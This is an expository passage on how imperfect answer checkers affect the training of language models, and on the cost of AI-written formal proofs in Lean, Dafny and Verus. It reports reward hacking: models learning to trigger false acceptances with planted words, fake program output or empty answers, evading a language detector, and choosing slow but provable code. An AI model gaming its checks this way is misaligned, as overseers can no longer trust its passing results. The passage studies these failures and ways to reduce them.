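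*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors in this kind of training. In one study of rule-based checkers, at least 99 percent of the math answers they accepted were correct, and they accepted 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Such checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, but they also accept some wrong ones. One checker Xin tested accepted whole numbers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

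A large share of a checker's rejections can be wrong. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were correct, and people who reviewed 200 of those disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause was ordinary words in an answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

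### How a false rejection affects the next attempt

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. If r is an attempt's reward, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, the method computes

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct:

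| Correct attempts accepted | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Neither | – | 0 |

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If the checker rejects one of the correct attempts, training discourages it along with the six wrong ones. If the checker rejects both, the model learns nothing from the problem. Hard problems are affected most because they have few correct attempts. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct attempt for about half of the problems, when about 35 percent actually had none.

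Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when a checker makes random errors. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and let

J = 1 − (false rejection rate) − (false acceptance rate).

In their idealized model of GRPO, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer has J = 1 − (false rejection rate), which is positive unless it rejects everything. Random false rejections alone can therefore slow learning but can't reverse it, provided that the model sometimes finds a correct answer.

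False rejections slow the final stage of learning most. Without them, the rewards hardly vary once almost every answer is correct, so a rare mistake gets a large negative advantage. Random rejections of correct answers keep the rewards varying, so a real mistake gets a smaller negative advantage. Late in training, the error rate p then shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the amount of training, so ten times as much training cuts the error rate by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

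In practice, training stops long before the theoretical endpoint, so a delay can also lower the final score. Rad and colleagues used checkers with a J of 0.3 to train a model to write Python programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model solved 16.0 percent of the test problems when most of the checker errors were false rejections and 14.6 percent when most were false acceptances. With no checker errors, it solved 20.8 percent.

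Other experiments found smaller losses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write Python, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20 percent of groups lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true losses could be bigger. If the chance of a reversal is f, the average training signal keeps its direction and has 1 − 2f of its strength, or 40 percent when f is 0.3. Reversing results for individual attempts at the same rate lowered accuracy more.

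### When the rejections follow a pattern

A rule-based checker usually makes the same mistake every time, so a model can learn to avoid triggering it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems with a checker that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical notation. The models first stopped using that notation and then learned arithmetic almost as well as models trained with a perfect checker.

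A more extreme checker rejected every correct answer that its language detector identified as English. At first it rejected nearly everything, but one model learned to answer in Chinese. Another kept writing in English and inserted repetitive words that confused the detector. Both models eventually improved at arithmetic.

Christiano's advice to send back work that is hard to check relies on the producer adapting in roughly this way. The Chinese answers show that satisfying the checker may make an answer less useful to the person who asked. The models also needed some way to get a correct answer accepted because, as Egashira and colleagues note, a model can't learn a subject from a checker that rejects every answer on it.

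Xu and colleagues tested whether correcting false rejections improves final accuracy. They used TinyV, a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rule-based checker rejects. They trained two models on 5,000 questions that tend to cause false rejections, with and without TinyV, and also on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. The standard score is the average of three common math tests.

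| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, hard-to-check test | Qwen2.5-7B, standard tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard-to-check test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check questions, with TinyV | 68.7 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 56.9 |
| Hard-to-check questions, rule-based checker only | 58.6 | 49.5 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
| Easily checked questions | 53.0 | 47.9 | 55.8 | 56.9 |

TinyV added 6 to 10 points on the hard-to-check test but much less on the standard ones. A rule-based checker graded the standard tests and may have missed some improvement. Xu and colleagues chose training questions that cause false rejections, so the gain would probably be smaller with ordinary training questions.

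Developers often leave out training questions that their checker can't handle, and the last row suggests that this can lower accuracy on such questions. The models trained on easily checked questions did worst on the hard-to-check test, although one of them did as well as any on the standard tests. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, because half of the hard-to-check test came from the same collection as the hard-to-check training questions.

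TinyV added only 6 percent to the training time, but any wrong answer it accepts is a new false acceptance. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Java's designers made a similar trade when they let a second verifier reconsider files with bad type tables, but that verifier was meant to be sound.

### How models exploit trained verifiers

False acceptances are more dangerous because training rewards a model for repeating the kinds of answers that were wrongly accepted. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and its arithmetic was still mostly correct, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3 percent. When the word was "python", the model gave made-up output from Python code it had not run. Its accuracy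 fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a perfect checker.

A checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it would harm the model. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that accepted answers close to the right one, and then a stricter version that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The stricter checker made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

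Language models that act as judges have weaknesses of this kind even when no one plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Yulai Zhao and colleagues in which a model trained against such a judge ended up producing only the words "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. In another experiment, by Tung-Ling Li, Yuhao Wu and Hongliang Liu, training collapsed in five of ten runs on math problems, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. The collapses stopped after they trained the judge to resist the tricks they had found, but a new search still turned up short strings that made the improved judges accept between 9 and 31 percent of wrong answers.

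The same limit applies to the verifiers in prover-verifier games. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every wrong solution that a model of the prover's kind could write, but they could test it only against particular attacks. After the first round, none of their attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Attacks on a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size kept working until the fifth round. Training can therefore make a verifier harder to fool, but a prover that trained longer or differently might still succeed.

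A stronger verifier can reduce the damage. Plesner and colleagues replaced program tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. A model trained against a 30-billion-parameter verifier scored 0.871, close to the 0.900 it scored with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it scored only 0.704. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as how many.

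Occasional use of a reliable checker also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth training step, models that had stopped improving recovered most of the lost accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually still kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. In experiments by Moya and colleagues, auditing only some responses could reduce accepted errors and make correct responses more common, if the correction was strong enough to outweigh the reward for errors.

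A proof checker avoids many of these problems, but it checks only the statement it receives. Gupta and Joshi discuss JURY-RL, a training method for math problems with no reference answers. The method picks an answer by a vote over the model's attempts and rewards that answer only if a prover can establish it in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with reference answers. However, a program first has to translate the question and answer into a formal statement, and only 84.5 percent of the answers that passed were correct.

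### Image classifiers that are easier to verify

Certified training aims to make a neural network easier for a sound checker to verify. An image classifier may label a photo correctly and then mislabel it after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. The specification requires the label to stay correct whenever every pixel is within ε of its original value. Deciding exactly whether a network meets this specification is NP-hard, and a verifier often runs out of time on an ordinary network.

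Interval bound propagation requires less computation and tracks ranges much as the eBPF verifier does. It starts with the smallest and largest possible value of each pixel and calculates a range for every value inside the network, layer by layer. The last layer gives a lower bound on the margin, the score of the right label minus the score of a wrong one. If the bound is above zero for every wrong label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

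Suppose an image has a single pixel x, which is 0.5 but may vary between 0.4 and 0.6. One network calculates 2x and x in its first layer, then computes 2x − x − 0.3. Another network computes x − 0.3 directly. Both return the same margin, which is never below 0.1. But in the first network, the method treats 2x, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, and x, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, as independent. Its lower bound is therefore 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, and it can't confirm that the label is safe.

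Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, which for two labels is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Certified training puts the lower bound in place of the margin:

| Network | Margin at x = 0.5 | Lower bound | Ordinary loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts x from 2x | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Uses x directly | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The ordinary loss is the same for both networks, but the certified loss is lower for the one that the checker can confirm. In this example, the network loses no accuracy by becoming verifiable. In practice, certified training also discourages useful calculations that produce wide ranges. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write that certified networks "generally perform far worse on clean data" than conventional ones.

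Results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, illustrate the loss of accuracy. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained with their method, SABR, to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range correctly classified about 79 percent of unaltered images. For about 63 percent of images, a verifier could prove that no change within that limit would cause a misclassification. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to about 52 and 35 percent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of unaltered images correctly, but attacks of the larger size fool them on almost every image, so a verifier can prove almost none of their classifications safe.

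Newer results are somewhat better, partly because earlier researchers had chosen poor training settings. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared certified training methods under the same conditions and found that almost all beat their published results, while the advantage of newer methods shrank considerably. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy, and for most methods they found some that beat earlier results on both. Among the methods, SABR generally did best when ordinary accuracy was the priority, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

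MTL-IBP makes the trade-off explicit. Its loss is

α · (certified loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on the worst altered image that an attack finds).

The attack part improves accuracy and resistance to known attacks, but a network trained on it alone is hard to verify. Raising α makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. A developer can therefore choose, within the method's limits, how much ordinary accuracy to give up for a guarantee.

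*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a second network to improve this trade-off. A teacher network first learns to resist attacks without having to be verifiable. A student network of the same design then learns to match the teacher's predictions while keeping its own interval bounds tight. Copying the teacher's predictions gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features. Like Kim and Lee's translator, the student benefits from a model that doesn't have to be easy to check. But the student has to classify new images itself, so it doesn't automatically keep the teacher's accuracy.

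More precise bounds often make training worse. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such bounds make the loss change more abruptly, which makes it harder to reduce. The best methods even use unsound estimates during training. This is safe because a separate, sound verifier examines the finished network and certifies only what it can prove. An error in the training signal can make the network less accurate or harder to verify, but it can't produce a false certificate.

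A trained verifier could guide a language model in the same way, with a proof checker making the final decision wherever there is a formal specification. The written math solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments have no formal specification, so a person or a trained verifier has to make the final decision and may accept a wrong solution if it is convincing enough.

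## The price of proofs when AI writes them

The capability lost by requiring proofs depends largely on their price. For example, the customer with the message-sorting program would certify the faster version only if the proof cost less than the extra speed was worth. Until recently, proofs about software took so much skilled labor that few producers would have paid for one. AI models have now made proofs about short programs cheap. But a producer may still choose a slower design because it is easier to prove correct, and somebody still has to write the specification.

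### Writing code and its proof together

In vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, and an AI model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, contrasts this with vibe coding, where a person describes a program in plain English and gets code that may contain bugs. He hopes people will write only the specifications and leave the rest to AI.

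Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give a small example of a verified program. Its specification says that for any whole number n ≥ 0, the result s must equal n(n + 1)/2. The program starts with i and s at 0. On each pass through a loop, it adds 1 to i and then adds i to s, and it stops when i reaches n. The proof needs the invariant

s = i(i + 1)/2.

Both sides are 0 at the start. Each pass adds i + 1 to s, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the invariant still holds for the new i. When the loop ends, i equals n and s has the required value. In vericoding, the person would write only the condition on n and the formula for s, and the model would supply the loop and the invariant.

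Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on thousands of such tasks in three systems. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that, like Verus, passes most of the reasoning to an SMT solver. In Lean, the model has to construct the proof itself. The models usually had five attempts per task:

| System | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
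|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The second column is closer to what a producer with one model could have expected, though people often quote the first. Even the second column's figures are somewhat too high, because when Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language.

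### About a dollar per proof

In May 2026, models were still bad at proving that ordinary working code was correct. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a specification and a correct Rust program. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, wrote an acceptable Verus proof for 13.82 percent of them with one attempt at each.

Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in Lean. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 theorems and ran three agents in parallel. The agents finished in about 35 hours at a total cost of $1,792.

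| Per proof | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 69.7 minutes |
| Cost | $1.20 | $2.40 | $5.67 |

Difficulty made less difference than one might expect. The median cost was $0.87 for the easiest group of theorems and $2.63 for the hardest.

Much of the improvement since May came from letting the model try again. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, and it proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. In the main result, restating the specifications for Lean might have made them easier to prove, but the Verus test eases this concern because it used the original specifications. Test suites also confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications, and an AI agent reviewed most of the rest without finding an error. However, the Verus proofs had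 been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

Weaker models can reduce the price further. Serbanuta and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, try every theorem first, and used Opus 5.5 only where Luna failed. Suppose an attempt by the cheap model costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the strong model always succeeds at a cost of C. The average cost is then

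c + (1 − p)C,

which is less than C whenever c is less than pC. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, so p was about 0.86. The recorded cost fell to $643, although some of Luna's sessions left no record and the median time per proof rose to 32 minutes. With a sound checker, the weak model's failures waste time but do no other harm.

These prices apply to recent models working with feedback. With most settings, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten theorems in a sample for about 50 cents to a dollar each, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely available models one attempt at each of 100 theorems. The best model proved 12, and three proved none.

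Longer programs are harder even for the strongest models. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) gave eight coding agents 159 Rust programs with handwritten specifications and allowed most of them up to 100 tool calls per program. Opus 5.5 proved 89 percent of the smaller programs, which average 87 lines, but 50 percent of the larger ones, which average 289. Overall it proved 73 percent, compared with 19 percent for the next best agent and 4 percent for the older Opus 4.5.

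Opus 5.5 might have done better with a bigger budget, since the agents in the contest study could run Lean any number of times for up to three hours. Some of Li and Wang's proofs were easier than proofs about the actual Rust code would have been, because their translation replaces rounded decimal numbers with exact ones and often ignores the size limits on whole numbers. These proofs therefore don't rule out rounding errors or overflow.

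In Opus 5.5's successful proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems accounted for almost half of all proof steps, and most of these theorems were about loops, recursion and invariants. Necula and Lee had to write such invariants by hand in 1996. AI models can now often find them, but theorems of this kind still take the most work.

### Solving a task and proving the solution

The most direct measure of how much capability is lost by requiring proofs compares how often a model solves a task with how often it solves the task and proves its solution correct. On VeriContest in May, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the problem description 97.51 percent of the time. When it also had to write the specification and the proof, it succeeded only 6.76 percent of the time.

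The separate scores show where the loss came from. GPT-5.5 wrote a good specification for 57.16 percent of problems, and it proved 13.82 percent when it received the specification and the code. If success at each step were independent, it would have completed all three with probability

0.9751 × 0.5716 × 0.1382 ≈ 0.077,

which is close to the actual result. If every proof had succeeded, the same calculation would give about 56 percent. By this estimate, proofs as reliable as Opus 5.5's would close more than half of the gap, and the rest would come almost entirely from specifications.

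A study of real software gives a similar picture. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had Claude Opus 4.8 fix 500 reported bugs in Python projects. Without a specification or a verifier, it produced a fix that passed hidden tests for 85.0 percent of them. They then repeated the experiment with three verification systems, with these average results:

| Specification | Passed the tests | Passed the tests when a proof was also required |
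|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| Correct one supplied | 95.1% | 94.2% |

With a correct specification, requiring a proof lowered the model's fix rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Giving the model the specification raised the rate by about 10 points, partly because the specification showed which functions needed changing. When Ma and colleagues told the model only where to make the change, its fix rate was 88.2 percent.

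The proofs in this study were fairly small, since a typical fix changed two functions and 14 lines. The model proved a version of its fix written in a language the verifier could handle. The proof assumed that the existing functions the fix called behaved as described, and AI auditors then judged whether the proved version matched the Python code. The loss of 0.9 points therefore comes from proving a small change, and the loss from certifying a whole Python project would be far larger.

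The tests also overstate how often the model succeeds when it doesn't have to supply proofs. Ma and colleagues had an AI auditor search for inputs on which the model's fixes behaved differently from the correct ones. Of the 500 fixes, 85.0 percent passed the hidden tests, but only 58.2 percent passed both the tests and the audit. So requiring proofs lowers a producer's success rate partly because wrong work no longer counts as a success.

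### Long proofs and the human effort they used to take

A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by AI agents shows how much work they can do when the statement to be proved is clear. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n > 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof has 129 pages, but Wiles could cite earlier results that the agents had to prove.

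Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that Claude's proof follows an account of Wiles's argument from 1995, while the human project uses a more modern proof. Lean accepts either, so a producer can use whichever is easier.

Elapsed time understates the computing involved. Thirty-six agents working continuously for 11 days would do more than a year of agent work. Claude also started from a proof that people had already written, and Fermat's theorem takes only a line to state. New software usually has neither an existing proof nor such a short statement of what must be proved.

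Proofs about software used to take years. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, had taken about 20 person-years. Their proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. In the same year, Xavier Leroy reported that the CompCert compiler had taken roughly three person-years and had 42,000 lines, about three-quarters of them proof.

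AI agents have since produced developments of that size, such as the 132,000 lines that Philipp's agents wrote. But line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, and agents may write longer proofs than people would. The contest programs are even less comparable to seL4. Each is short and stands alone, while a kernel's functions share data, so a change to one can invalidate proofs about many others.

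Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested in *Vero* whether agents can handle such connections. They converted 43 software projects into Lean tasks with a total of 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. GPT-5.5, at high effort and with a 90-minute limit, completed 27 projects, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. These models predate Opus 5.5, and some were still making progress when time ran out.

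GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications and completed 63 percent of the projects, which had an average of about 63 specifications each. If its failures had been spread at random, its chance of completing an average project would have been 0.873⁶³, or about 0.02 percent, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants. Retrying each specification separately would probably not help much until the agent discovered those invariants.

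Proofs haven't become much shorter relative to the code. The median GPT-5.5 run ended with 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code. AI has greatly reduced the human labor of writing proofs, but the checker still has to process all those lines.

### Programs that are easy to prove but slow

The loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to n takes n passes, although the formula in its specification gives the answer in one step. The verifier accepts either method because the specification doesn't cover speed. A model searching for a provable program may therefore choose a slow one.

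Breen and colleagues found that this matters in practice. Their system verified Dafny programs for 127 of 200 easy and medium contest problems. They then translated the verified programs into Python and ran them under the contest's limits on time and memory:

| Difficulty | Verified | Ran within the limits | Too slow | Used too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

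None gave a wrong answer, but only 38 of the 127, or 30 percent, were usable in the contest. Some of the slowness came from the translation, because Dafny's sets and other data structures run slowly in Python. The rest came from the methods the model chose, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

Ye and colleagues found five clearer cases of this choice, in which an agent replaced an efficient but hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. With the simpler algorithms, the agents proved all 250 specifications involved. When they had to use the original algorithms, they proved only 201. Five cases out of 172 is a small share, but the researchers found them by manual inspection and may have missed others.

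Letting agents write their own code didn't help overall. Among the 172 pairings of an agent with a project, 13 succeeded only when the agent could write its own code, and 17 succeeded only when it received the code. Agents tended to settle on a design early, and when a proof got stuck, they kept working on the proof instead of changing the code.

A producer can often avoid the loss of speed by choosing an efficient program before proving it. The contest programs that Opus 5.5 proved had already met the online judges' time limits. Kim and Lee's separate translator reduces the legibility tax in a similar way, by letting the solver concentrate on the answer. If the model has to write the program and the proof together, the specification can limit the number of steps, but the model must then also prove that the program stays within that limit.

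Some verified software loses little or no speed. Leroy reported in 2009 that programs ran about 7 percent slower when compiled with CompCert than with GCC at its first optimization level, and 12 percent slower than with GCC at its second. CompCert had fewer optimizations because each one needed a proof or a verified validator. Philipp's SAT proof checker and Keel, whose developers cared about speed and measured it, were at least as fast as their unverified counterparts.

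When proofs take less work to produce, efficient designs should become more attractive, since simplifying the program no longer saves the producer much effort. But an acceptance rule that rewards any program with a valid proof gives a model no incentive to choose an efficient design.

### Writing the specification

Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four months, a small fraction of the 20 person-years spent on the proof. AI has changed that balance. When a proof costs a dollar, an hour of a person's work on the specification probably costs far more than the proof.

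Specifications can be about half as long as the programs they describe. Li and Wang's specifications average 87 lines of Lean, for Rust programs that average 171 lines. They wrote the specifications by hand and used an AI reviewer to check for missed cases.

A specification for one of the bugs in Ma and colleagues' study shows what the writer has to think of. A plotting library was cutting off part of a histogram because it miscalculated the area the plot needed. The specification requires the plot's boundary to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch a point. Without the second condition, the library could return a boundary far larger than the histogram and still meet the specification.

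Opus 4.8 often wrote incomplete specifications. When Ma and colleagues asked the model to write both a specification and a program that met it, an average of 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit by other AI models. The most common failure, in 42.5 percent of cases, was covering only part of what the bug report required. The model usually described the functions it included correctly but left out others that also needed fixing. This explains why proving its programs against its own specifications didn't help it fix more bugs.

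A high rate of successful proofs can hide how little the proofs establish. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier vericoding method using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on a set of simple Python tasks, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no condition on what the result should be. For those programs, Dafny had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would stop.

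Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to have such a condition and to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.82 percent failed on a harder set. Faulty specifications could be a cause, though they point out that there are other possible causes. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would then pass verification, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

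On the harder set, the system produced a correct, verified program from the description alone in 7.79 percent of attempts. Opus 4.7 is older than the model that proved every VeriContest theorem, so newer models may do better. Still, writing a proof for a finished specification is much easier than producing a verified program from a description.

Testing can improve specifications with little effort. Xie and colleagues turned most of their specifications into programs that check whether an output is acceptable, then ran them on deliberately wrong outputs. This revealed 60 incomplete specifications, even though human experts had reviewed them. One was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

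To generate the wrong outputs, Xie and colleagues needed programs that already gave the right ones. A new project has no such programs, so its owner must work out some of the right outputs another way.
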